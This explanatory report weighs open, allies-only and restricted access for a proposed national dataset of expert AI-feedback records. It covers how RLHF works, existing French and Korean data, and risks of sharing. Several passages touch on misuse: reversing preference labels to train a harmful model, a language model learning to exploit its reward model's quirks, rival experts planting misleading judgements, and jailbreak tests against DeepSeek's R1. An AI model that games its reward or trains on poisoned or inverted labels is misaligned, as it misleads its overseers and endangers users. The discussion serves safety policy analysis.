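# Access terms for a national alignment dataset: open release, allies only, or restricted

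## What is a national alignment dataset, and what access terms are proposed for it?

A national alignment dataset would be a large, publicly funded collection of expert judgements about how AI systems should behave and where they go wrong. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Experts such as doctors, lawyers, chemists and security engineers would review AI outputs and supply judgements, corrections, rankings and written reasons, together called expert feedback data. Developers and public bodies would use the collection to train AI systems, test them and oversee them in use.

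As of December 2026, no government appears to have built the proposed dataset, though a defence ministry could hold something similar without announcing it. France and South Korea have published state-funded data that covers part of what the dataset would include. A government that paid for the full dataset would have to decide who may use it: anyone in the world, organisations at home and in allied countries, or only users it has vetted.

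### How a model learns from people's judgements

A language model's first training teaches it to continue text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a later stage that trains the model to produce answers people rate highly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how the AI company Anthropic did it, in a paper that also urged developers to share alignment data. The steps are these:

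1. A person types a question or request, and the model produces two answers.
2. The person picks the better answer. Records of such choices are called preference data.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of these records, so that it predicts how people would rate an answer.
4. Developers train the first model again, this time to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

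The reward model gives each answer a score. If one answer scores Δ higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A later method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of record without a separate reward model.

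An invented record shows what an expert would add:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril, my blood pressure tablet? |
| Answer A | Yes. Ibuprofen is sold without a prescription and is safe with blood pressure medicines. |
| Answer B | An occasional dose is fine for many people, but regular use can raise your blood pressure and harm your kidneys. Ask a pharmacist whether paracetamol would suit you better. |
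| Ranking | B is better than A. |
| Written reason | A is wrong for this drug. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and the two together can injure the kidneys, above all in someone who also takes a diuretic. B conveys the risk but should have asked about kidney disease. |
| Expert's field | Clinical pharmacology |
| Expert's identifier | P-0417 |

Training an ordinary reward model requires only the first four rows. A member of the public could have filled those in, and might well have chosen A, which is shorter and more reassuring.

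Anthropic's experience suggests that raters' expertise matters. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful. They did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The reward models also missed factual errors. In the worst example, they scored a fluent account of US presidential elections, which put the number of electors at 270 instead of 538, well above a plain admission of not knowing. Once errors are too subtle for raters to notice, training no longer penalises them. That is the main reason to pay for specialists, and it has probably grown stronger since 2022, because the models have improved and their remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

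The Anthropic collection contained about 160,000 comparisons. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, so a small group's taste can strongly influence a model. Reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data produced a similar improvement. A national dataset would therefore benefit from being large, but each further gain in accuracy would require more additional data than the last.

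### What the dataset would hold

Most of the volume would be training records like the one above, without the reason or the personal details: questions, answers and rankings.

Written reasons are rarer in existing collections. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gathered them from 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored each answer on a sliding scale from 1 to 100, then wrote a comment, 29 words long on average, on what was good, bad or missing. Most earlier datasets recorded only a choice between two answers. A written reason adds information that the choice lacks. The pharmacologist's note, for example, gives the mechanism of the harm and a fault in the better answer, neither of which anyone could recover from "B is better than A".

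Rating guidelines tell contributors what to reward. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and otherwise left them to use their own judgement. Kirk and colleagues deliberately didn't define a good answer because they wanted to record how people disagree. A government that wanted consistent judgements from thousands of specialists would need much more detailed guidelines, covering, for instance, how much caution a medical answer should carry before it stops being useful. They might run to a few dozen pages, far shorter than the training records, but anyone who had them could hire their own raters and follow them.

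A held-out test set consists of items kept from developers, so that a model can be tested on material it has not seen. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% of their main dataset for testing. Another of their experiments shows why separate data is necessary. They trained one reward model on each half of the dataset, then trained a language model to score well on the first and used the second as an independent check. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent improvement came from the language model learning the quirks of the reward model used to train it.

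The nearest US government example is the AI Technology Evaluation, a testing programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, announced in July 2026. It will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Unlike training records, which are useful only to developers who can train on them, such a test set loses its value if developers can train on it.

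The remaining component is contributor details. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile covering age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and country of residence, though contributors could decline to answer. Researchers can use such profiles to check whose views a model has learned. The profiles also create a risk of re-identification, meaning that someone works out who a person is from data with the names removed. The risk is higher for specialists than for the general public because, for example, Britain has few clinical pharmacologists with a given employer and a recognisable way of writing.

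### What exists already

Frontier AI laboratories collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves, according to *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025). Some people in AI safety have considered filling the gap privately. *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org* explains why one team dropped such a plan. The team found that collecting human data took researchers a lot of time, but attributed this mostly to the difficulty of working with people, since existing suppliers were doing a reasonable job. In the discussion of *Idea*, a forum proposal for an alignment dataset for very capable models, a researcher who had built datasets advised gathering only data that someone would want to use immediately. Both points also apply to a government building a dataset.

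The French government runs the closest thing to a national preference dataset. Its public website compar:IA, which opened in October 2024, lets visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) reported in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the material in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed a consolidated release containing 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 reactions.

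The votes come from the general public. The site requires no account and doesn't record voters' professions, so votes from experts such as pharmacologists can't be identified. The data includes little legal, healthcare or other professional work, partly because people hesitate to type confidential material into a service that may publish it. Termignon and colleagues suggest specialised versions for regulated professions, with selected participants and stricter access conditions. These would be much closer to a national alignment dataset, but they are only a proposal so far.

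South Korea went further in one respect, by paying for safety data as part of a national AI programme. On 27 August 2026 its science ministry opened 29 datasets, about 35.4 million records, that five Korean companies had built while competing to develop home-grown models. The state had put 15 billion won into the data in 2025, according to *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026), a note on the release by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The collection includes user preference data from the company Upstage, according to Kim's *Dokpamo's 5 Teams Analyze 35.44 Million AI Data Points* (2026). It also includes about 10,000 "red-team" records from SK Telecom, roughly 0.03% of the total, which reflect Korean law and social values and are used to test whether a model behaves safely. Most of the collection is ordinary training material, such as text, video and speech, and the ministry's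 stated purpose is to strengthen the Korean AI industry.

Britain has put public money into the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include the UK AI Security Institute, but the fund has not announced a dataset.

### The three access terms

Open release means that anyone in any country can download the data. A public licence sets the conditions for all users, and nobody has to sign it. compar:IA uses the French state's Open Licence 2.0, and its consolidated release also carries a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source. The terms still restrict some uses, since users may analyse proprietary models' answers but may not train on them.

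A government cannot reverse publication. It can take down the page, but not the copies people have already downloaded, and it may not know where they are. By February 2026, 778 people had requested access to the French datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The French government's portal offered the same datasets with no request needed, so no complete list of holders exists.

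Allies-only access limits the data to organisations in the sponsoring country and in named partner countries. Each recipient would sign a data use agreement, a contract that limits how it can use, share and store the data, and the governments would need to agree on which countries to include. The choice is partly reversible. The sponsor can stop sending new data, remove a country from the list and demand deletion, but it has to trust recipients to delete every copy.

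South Korea's release resembles an allies-only scheme, except that it covers only one country. Accounts differ on who has access. Shin & Kim describe the data as free to any Korean national, while Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026) reports that it is open to anyone in South Korea. The difference would affect a foreign engineer in Seoul or a Korean engineer in California, and a scheme covering several countries would have to decide for each one whether access depends on nationality or location.

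Under restricted access, the sponsor gives vetted users, at home or abroad, access case by case and under binding conditions. A user applies, the sponsor checks who they are and what they plan to do, and the two sign a data use agreement for that purpose. The paperwork might resemble the application form (*인공지능 학습용 데이터 사용신청서*) used by AI Hub, the Korean state platform that hosts the 29 datasets. The form requires the applicant's name and date of birth as on an identity document, their employer, up to three datasets with a purpose for each, and acceptance of the terms of use.

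The sponsor can add a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where users analyse data but cannot copy it out. Korea has a similar facility. *AI Hub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, lists a "Safe Zone" through which users reach the platform's restricted datasets, and some of the 29 new datasets are held there and require a separate application. Restricted access is the easiest of the three options to reverse, particularly in an enclave, where the sponsor can close an account. It is not fully reversible, because a user who has trained a reward model on the data and taken the model away keeps what the model learned.

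Allies-only access depends on where an organisation is based, while restricted access depends on who the user is and what they intend to do with the data. A careless company in a partner country could therefore qualify for allies-only access but not restricted access, and the reverse could be true of a respected university group in a rival country. A government can loosen the terms later, but it can't restrict the dataset once it has released it openly.

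### What the sponsor would want from the terms

Four aims bear on the choice of access terms, and they conflict. One is to make AI safer everywhere. A wrong answer about ibuprofen can hurt a patient whichever country's model produced it, so this aim favours letting every developer train on data that corrects it. Another aim, national advantage, favours restricting access to the data. The Korean official in charge of AI policy called the 29 datasets valuable assets that contain the companies' training strategies, and a foundation for the country's self-sufficiency in AI.

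Another aim is fairness to contributors. The pharmacologist behind P-0417, for example, gave time and professional judgement and may care about pay, credit, anonymity and which companies use the work. The last aim is to set rules that the sponsor can enforce, which means it can check whether people follow them and act when someone breaks them, even if that person is in a country whose courts will not help.

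## What would be gained by releasing the data to everyone?

Open release would let anyone train on the data, test models with it and check other people's results. That includes small laboratories, auditors and academics whom a sponsor would never have thought to invite. The case for it assumes that sharing costs little, that outsiders would use the data, that their use would make AI safer, and that few people could do harm with it. There is good evidence for the first two assumptions. Whether the last two hold depends on the kind of record.

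### Anthropic's argument for sharing

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for public alignment data in a section of their RLHF paper headed "Alignment Data as a Public Good". They did not think researchers alone should decide how AI systems ought to behave. At the time, private companies made these choices out of public view, and the people in charge had a financial interest in the outcome. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise build a high-quality set of comparisons, governed so that more of society had a say. Developers could use it for training and testing, and it might begin to set standards for how AI should behave. They called this a speculative possibility. A national dataset would be one version of it, although a government also has its own interests, especially on questions about itself.

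Bai and colleagues argued for sharing the data because safety researchers need to test each other's results, and they can't while each company keeps its knowledge to itself. They had used preference data about summaries that OpenAI had published, and they regretted that few alignment researchers released theirs. They expected companies to object that the data came from users' conversations and was therefore private, so they proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. They also feared that the whole industry would become less safe if companies came to treat alignment data as protection against competitors. A publicly funded dataset built by recruited experts avoids both problems, since it contains no customer conversations and its owner has no market share to defend.

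### Could anyone do harm with the data?

Bai and colleagues accepted that people could use language models for harm, but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". They contradicted this on the next page, in their discussion of wider impacts, where they wrote that a developer who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. The developer only has to swap the labels in the preference data, and the same training then rewards the worse answer. Swapping the ranking in the ibuprofen record shown earlier would teach a model to tell patients that the combination is safe. Researchers training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, once accidentally introduced a bug that reversed the sign, and the model learned to write negative text that still read naturally.

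Ordinary records would probably give a malicious user little help. Anyone who wants a model that gives bad medical advice can write bad examples, or have another model write them, without a pharmacologist's help. The sponsor would be paying for experts to tell subtly wrong answers from right ones, and the only malicious users with much use for that are those who want errors that doctors would miss.

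The claim is roughly right for crowdworkers' opinions about helpful answers, but wrong for some of the expert feedback in dangerous fields that a national dataset would contain. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers, mostly laypeople, to provoke harmful answers and then choose the more harmful of two. A chemist doing the same job would mark which of two routes to a nerve agent was more likely to work, and might write down why the other would fail. That note would be useful to a poisoner who had never trained a model. Anthropic made its helpfulness data available when the paper appeared and planned to release the harmlessness data later.

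### In what sense the data is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and keeping people out is impossible or very costly. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a report led from Oxford with co-authors from several Chinese institutions, contrasts public goods with club goods. Many people can use a club good at once, but its owner can shut others out, as publishers do with academic journals.

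By that definition, an unreleased alignment dataset is a club good, because one laboratory's training run doesn't use it up but a password can keep other laboratories out. It would become a public good only once published, so calling it a public good doesn't justify publishing it. There is an economic reason to publish, which is that an extra copy costs almost nothing, so excluding someone who would benefit is a waste unless that person's use harms others. Held-out test sets are the exception, since training on them spoils them as tests.

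Blomquist and colleagues mainly treated safe and reliable AI systems as the public good, and noted that the tools for achieving them may be excludable. A company pays the full cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit, so it tends to do too little. This is a reason for public funding under any access terms. The report's idea of a "weakest link" problem supports wide access more directly. In such a problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, just as an outbreak in one country can threaten the rest. If AI safety works this way, basic safety tools would need to reach every country where people develop or deploy AI, and an allies-only scheme would exclude some of those countries.

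The same report gives reasons for caution. According to the report, some safety work, such as testing protocols and tools for detecting harmful content, can be separated from work that makes AI more capable, but alignment research and reliability improvements are closely tied to capability. A national dataset would contain both sorts of material, since test questions mostly measure a model while expert corrections also improve it. To share safety advances without compromising security, the report suggests trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, which is closer to restricted access than to open release.

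*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should publish their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations while keeping their capabilities private. In its example, the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it classifies the method, rivals keep using less safe methods, and the risk that somebody loses control of an AI system is unchanged. If it publishes the method, rivals' systems become safer and the United States keeps its lead, because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The post argues that agencies are unlikely to publish voluntarily, so legislatures should require it, and that an independent authority should decide what counts as alignment.

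The post concedes that RLHF improves both alignment and capability. For such mixed methods, it recommends removing the details that would help capability and, where that is impossible, accepting a small disadvantage. It doesn't estimate the size of that disadvantage, and elsewhere it states that publication has no strategic downside, which can't be true of the mixed methods. The recommendation is also harder to apply to data than to methods. An engineer can leave a step out of a published procedure, but nothing can be removed from the pharmacologist's ranking, because the same ranking makes an answer both safer and more useful.

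### What earlier releases led to

The best-documented foreign use of an open American feedback dataset is in mathematics. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions to maths problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a screening test that admitted only labellers who agreed with OpenAI's reference labels at least 75% of the time. Developers use such data to train a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer instead of the answer as a whole.

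The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had been training process reward models on cheaper labels. Its software took a solution up to a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and judged the step by how often those attempts reached the right answer. To check this method, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained otherwise similar reward models on different labels and compared them:

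| Source of the labels | Samples | Finding the first wrong step (average score out of 100) | Picking the best of eight answers (average % correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Repeated completion by a model | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The human labels were much better for finding errors, even with less than a third as many samples. They had no such advantage for picking answers, and none of the three reward models beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that repeated completion did worse because its labels are noisy. A model can make a mistake in one step and still reach the right answer, so faulty steps get labelled as correct.

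The comparison led the team to change its method. It kept only the samples, roughly 40% of the total, on which repeated completion and the judging model agreed about where the error lay. It then trained reward models and published them. OpenAI's data thus helped a Chinese competitor find a fault in its own approach, and researchers everywhere got the improved models. Whether this is a gain for safety is debatable, because a model that finds faulty reasoning is useful both for overseeing other models and for making them better at maths. The next section discusses this problem.

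Data has flowed out of China as well. In 2023 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released UltraFeedback, a large set of model answers rated by OpenAI's GPT-4, and the US company Hugging Face used it to train its Zephyr chat model.

Anthropic published records of people attacking its models to provoke harmful answers, and HELM, an independent testing platform, uses them to test models from many companies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cited HELM's results and listed scores on the Anthropic set of 96.2% for its R1 model and 99.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Buyers and regulators can compare such scores across companies and countries only because the test is open to everyone.

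These cases are a partial record. Nobody has to report what they do with open data, and developers have more reason to publish a new method than to announce that they trained on someone else's examples. People abroad, including direct competitors, clearly use open feedback data, but these releases do not show how much safer their models are as a result.

### Measured effects in genetics

Biologists have a longer history of open data, and its successes were sometimes hard to foresee. AlphaFold2, the AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of more than 200,000 experimental results that thousands of researchers built over 50 years. *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects* (DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly, 2025) cites that example and proposes that the US government pay nonprofit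 organisations to build more such collections, with awards of up to $50 million each. But it also allows for an embargo of one or two years on some data, and for restricting some users' access on biosecurity grounds.

One success can't show how much restrictions reduce research. Two economic studies come closer because each examined a case where the rules changed for some research materials but not for similar ones.

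The Human Genome Project, a public effort, posted gene sequences online within 24 hours of producing them. Its private competitor, Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 and used contracts to control the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, but they could not redistribute it, and anyone with a commercial discovery had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Celera had lost this control by 2003, when the public project had sequenced all of these genes.

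Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications, against 2.1 for the others, and about 3% were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4%. Some of that gap probably arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, so Williams also followed the same genes before and after Celera's control ended, and compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Across these approaches, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. Knowledge about the genes that became public in 2003 did not catch up, even after the restriction ended, and the results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

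The second study concerns laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering them, called Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers who wanted these mice had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to replace these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The terms for mice made by other methods did not change.

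Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 strains of mice, 130 of them Cre-lox or Onco. Scientists who use a strain customarily cite the original paper, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. After the agreements, annual citations to the affected papers rose by about 30% relative to the rest (22% in the first three years and 43% after that). Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was not statistically significant. The new work also covered more varied subjects. In the journal version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) added that easier access had not reduced the creation of new engineered mice.

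The finding about newcomers is probably the most relevant to a national alignment dataset. A sponsor that vets applicants will tend to admit established laboratories with obvious projects, and the mouse evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from other people. Celera's case shows that delay is also harmful. Delay may do more harm in AI, where feedback on an old model's mistakes loses value once a new model makes different ones. Anthropic refreshed its models and data about once a week for much the same reason. A two-year embargo would be tolerable for protein data but would leave alignment data largely out of date.

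A government that funds a dataset from taxes also does not need the prospect of sales as an incentive to produce it, so one common defence of restrictions does not apply. That defence might apply to Celera. Williams did not assess whether the prospect of selling its data brought the company into the race. If it did, the restrictions might have sped up the sequencing enough to outweigh the harm they caused.

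The studies provide less evidence about open release itself. DuPont's mice were never openly available to everyone, because academics still had to fill in a form and the agreements did not cover companies. The measured gain came from replacing a slow, expensive process with a quick, cheap one, and a well-run scheme for vetted users could achieve much of that. Celera's terms are a closer test of open release, since academics had free access and research still suffered, though Celera's patent applications on its genes may have deterred researchers. The gain from release also depends on whether substitutes exist. Nobody can study Huntington's disease with a different gene, whereas a developer without expert feedback can use machine-made labels, as Alibaba did, and lose some quality. Both studies also measured research output, and while more work on a disease gene is almost always welcome, more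 work with alignment data might include work by a rival army.

### Would careless developers use it?

One objection to open release is that developers who neglect safety will ignore free safety data, and those who take it will use only what improves their products. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model the company released in January 2025 for anyone to download, is a partial test of this objection.

DeepSeek used free safety data, at least for testing. Its paper reports results on six public test sets. On one of them, a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, R1 without extra protection had a safety score of 35%, against 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. On the company's own 1,120 test questions, R1 without extra protection gave unsafe answers to about 25%, compared with 22% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11%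 for Claude.

DeepSeek's remedy was a filter on its own service. Software checks each question against a list of keywords, and a second model reviews the conversations it flags. This cut unsafe answers to 8.5%, but the filter does not come with the downloaded model, and DeepSeek could only recommend that others build one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, concluded that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training and found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3. The objection is therefore partly right, because the existence of free safety data had not made R1 safe by the time people could download it. DeepSeek did use free data to measure R1's safety, but the comparison it published relies partly on scores recorded in April 2025, three months after the release.

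Open data has allowed outsiders to expose a careless developer and to offer a safer version of its model. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that Robust Intelligence, a division of the US company Cisco, worked with the University of Pennsylvania to try 50 HarmBench prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and the model blocked none of them. The paper then tests DeepSeek's models in Chinese. Another group retrained R1 to be safer, and *RealSafe-R1* (2025) compares the retrained models with the originals on public test sets, including 254 harmful prompts that real users had typed into ChatGPT. The group could do this because DeepSeek had published the model itself. Outsiders can test a closed model and complain about the results, but they can't repair it.

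A developer who uses a national dataset's guidance on being useful but skips its examples of when to refuse could end up with a more dangerous product than if it had ignored the data. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The sponsor can't prevent this selective use once the data is public, but it has some control over how easily developers can separate the safety content from the rest. In the ibuprofen record, the safer answer is also the more accurate one, so a developer who wants the accuracy also gets the safety. Records about refusing to help a poisoner have no such commercial appeal, and a developer can quickly delete them.

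## Does making a rival's AI safer make everyone safer?

Making a rival's AI safer usually makes everyone safer if the rival was going to deploy its systems anyway. Better safety data then makes accidents less likely, including accidents that would have hurt people in other countries. This may not hold if fear of accidents was holding the rival back, because it may deploy many more systems once they are safer. The same data tends to make models more useful, so a sponsor that shares it may give up part of its lead.

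### Accidents that cross borders

A foreign model's mistakes most easily affect the sponsoring country's citizens when they use the model themselves. A patient in Ohio might ask DeepSeek's R1 a medical question, for example, so an American dataset that led DeepSeek to correct the model's medical answers would protect Americans.

Other accidents could hurt people who had never used the system. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, mentions the spread of dangerous biotechnology, international crises started by failures of autonomous military systems, and large accidents in AI systems that the world economy depends on. As an earlier case of automated systems causing sudden losses, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) cites the 2010 "flash crash", when share-trading algorithms drove a selling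 frenzy that briefly wiped out over a trillion dollars.

Expert feedback would prevent only some of these accidents. A pharmacologist's corrections would improve medical advice, but they wouldn't stop a missile-warning system from misreading a radar signal. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for records that correct the kinds of errors in a rival's systems that might harm other countries.

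### Why the United States shared nuclear locks

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, or PAL, a device that prevents anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. It addressed the danger of an unintended nuclear war. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), President Eisenhower had allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start such a war.

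In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

Pakistan was a harder case. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, raising the overall risk. A government that worries about rogue officers has a reason to keep its weapons hard to use, and reliable locks remove it.

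In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of such transfers, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding concluded that a shared interest in avoiding accidents is not enough, because the complexity of the technology and the ties between the experts who would pass it on also matter. Citing Ding's work, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. More complex devices require detailed technical exchanges, which require trust. RAND likewise attributes the Soviet success partly to earlier contact between experts, and argues that a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan despite otherwise favourable circumstances.

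Unlike a PAL, an alignment dataset would make a rival's systems more capable as well as safer, which is a reason for more caution than the United States needed with the Soviet Union. A dataset would also be much easier to transfer, since a foreign engineer can download training records and use them without meeting the people who wrote them. The rival would still have to trust that the sponsor had not planted misleading records, and contact between experts would help build that trust.

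Those contacts are now limited, at least in the nuclear field. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### What RLHF data would give a rival

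RAND describes RLHF as directly dual-use. Developers can use it to train a model to support freedom and equality, or to support Chinese Communist Party ideology. If raters mark down every answer that criticises the ruling party, the model learns not to criticise it.

GPT-4 is an example of how much a model's behavior depends on what raters reward. According to *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible and only later trained it to be harmless. When an outside tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version, which OpenAI never planned to release, suggested assassinating leaders in the field by name.

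This argument is weaker against sharing data than against sharing the technique, which is already public. A government that wants a model to follow the party line needs raters who enforce it, and ratings from another country's pharmacologists would not help with that. The sponsor's records would mainly give a rival professional knowledge, which would make its models more accurate and so more useful for both good and bad purposes.

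RAND gives two other examples of safety work that can improve capability. Developers could train a model to carry out cyberattacks using a test designed to measure that ability. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers with less computing power, including Chinese companies subject to US export controls. The first example applies directly to a national dataset, because good test questions with expert answers are also good training examples.

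One reply is that Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway. RAND accepts there is some truth in this, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The next section discusses how far restrictions could delay a rival.

### Criteria for cooperation between rivals

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers from organizations including Oxford, RAND and several AI safety institutes and think tanks, identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judge it easier to cooperate on methods for verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They mention RLHF as a safety method that also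 improves performance, but they do not assess expert feedback data, for which their criteria give mixed results.

Expert feedback could make the best models more capable if specialists focused on questions those models still get wrong. Leading developers in every country would benefit, which is a problem only if the sponsor thinks faster progress is itself dangerous. Examples of when to refuse a request, by contrast, would add little capability.

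The risk of helping a rival catch up is more serious. The sponsor's own laboratories would have the data under any of the three access terms, so publishing it can only help other developers relative to them. How much it would help is uncertain and would depend on the task, as it did when Alibaba used OpenAI's human labels. A rival would probably gain most in fields where it has few specialists or where machine-made labels are unreliable.

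Sensitive information is a problem for only some records. Bucknall and colleagues point out that studying how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A security engineer's written reason might contain the same knowledge, for instance by explaining why an attack on a particular control system would work. The ibuprofen record contains nothing like this. To avoid the problem, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

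The paper warns mainly that a partner might do harm by inserting a hidden weakness into something the two sides build together, or by misusing shared resources. Publishing a dataset gives a rival no access to the sponsor's computers, but the rival could still misuse the records, for example by reversing the labels. The danger would be greater if the sponsor invited the rival's experts to contribute, because they could submit misleading judgements that the sponsor's own laboratories would then train on.

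The dataset's rating guidelines meet these criteria better than its training records do. A written rule about how much caution a medical answer needs resembles the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. Professionals in many countries already know most of what such a rule contains, although detailed guidelines would help a rival that wanted to hire its own raters.

### How alignment work can backfire

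Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, advise governments and foundations on which alignment work to support. They identify four ways in which such work could increase large-scale risks:

- The relative progress problem arises when alignment work speeds up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards.
- A false sense of security can lead people to skip precautions that they would otherwise have taken.
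- In the dangerous valley, a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but still too dangerous for society.
- The bad principal problem concerns who controls the system. If a malicious government or company trains a model to do what it wants, better alignment makes the model a more effective tool for misuse.

All four problems could apply to a shared dataset. A rival's engineers might train a model on a large set of American medical judgements and conclude that the model was safe, even though the judgements covered few of the conditions seen in their own hospitals. An authoritarian government's police might value a model that followed instructions more reliably. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They still expect that governments can manage these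 problems well enough for government support of alignment to be highly beneficial.

The dangerous valley is the least obvious of the four, and an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose a company would earn $10 million by deploying a system, and an accident would cause $100 million of damage, of which the company would pay $40 million. The company profits on average if the chance of an accident is below 25%. If its earnings are the only benefit, society gains only when the chance is below 10%.

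If shared data reduces the chance from 30% to 20%, the company deploys a system it would otherwise have held back, and society loses $10 million on average. If the data instead reduces the chance to 5%, society gains $5 million on average. A small safety improvement can therefore be worse than none, even when a larger one would help.

### How many more deployments would cancel the gain?

A rival that already deploys AI systems might respond to better safety by deploying more of them. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". It worries in particular about military systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable.

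Suppose a rival makes 100 deployments a year, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 10 a year. If sharing the dataset cuts the chance to 6% and the rival still makes 100 deployments, the expected number falls to 6. But if the rival deploys more after sharing, the expected number stays below 10 only if deployments grow by a factor of less than 10/6, or about 1.67. If deployments double, the expected number rises to 12, even though each deployment is safer.

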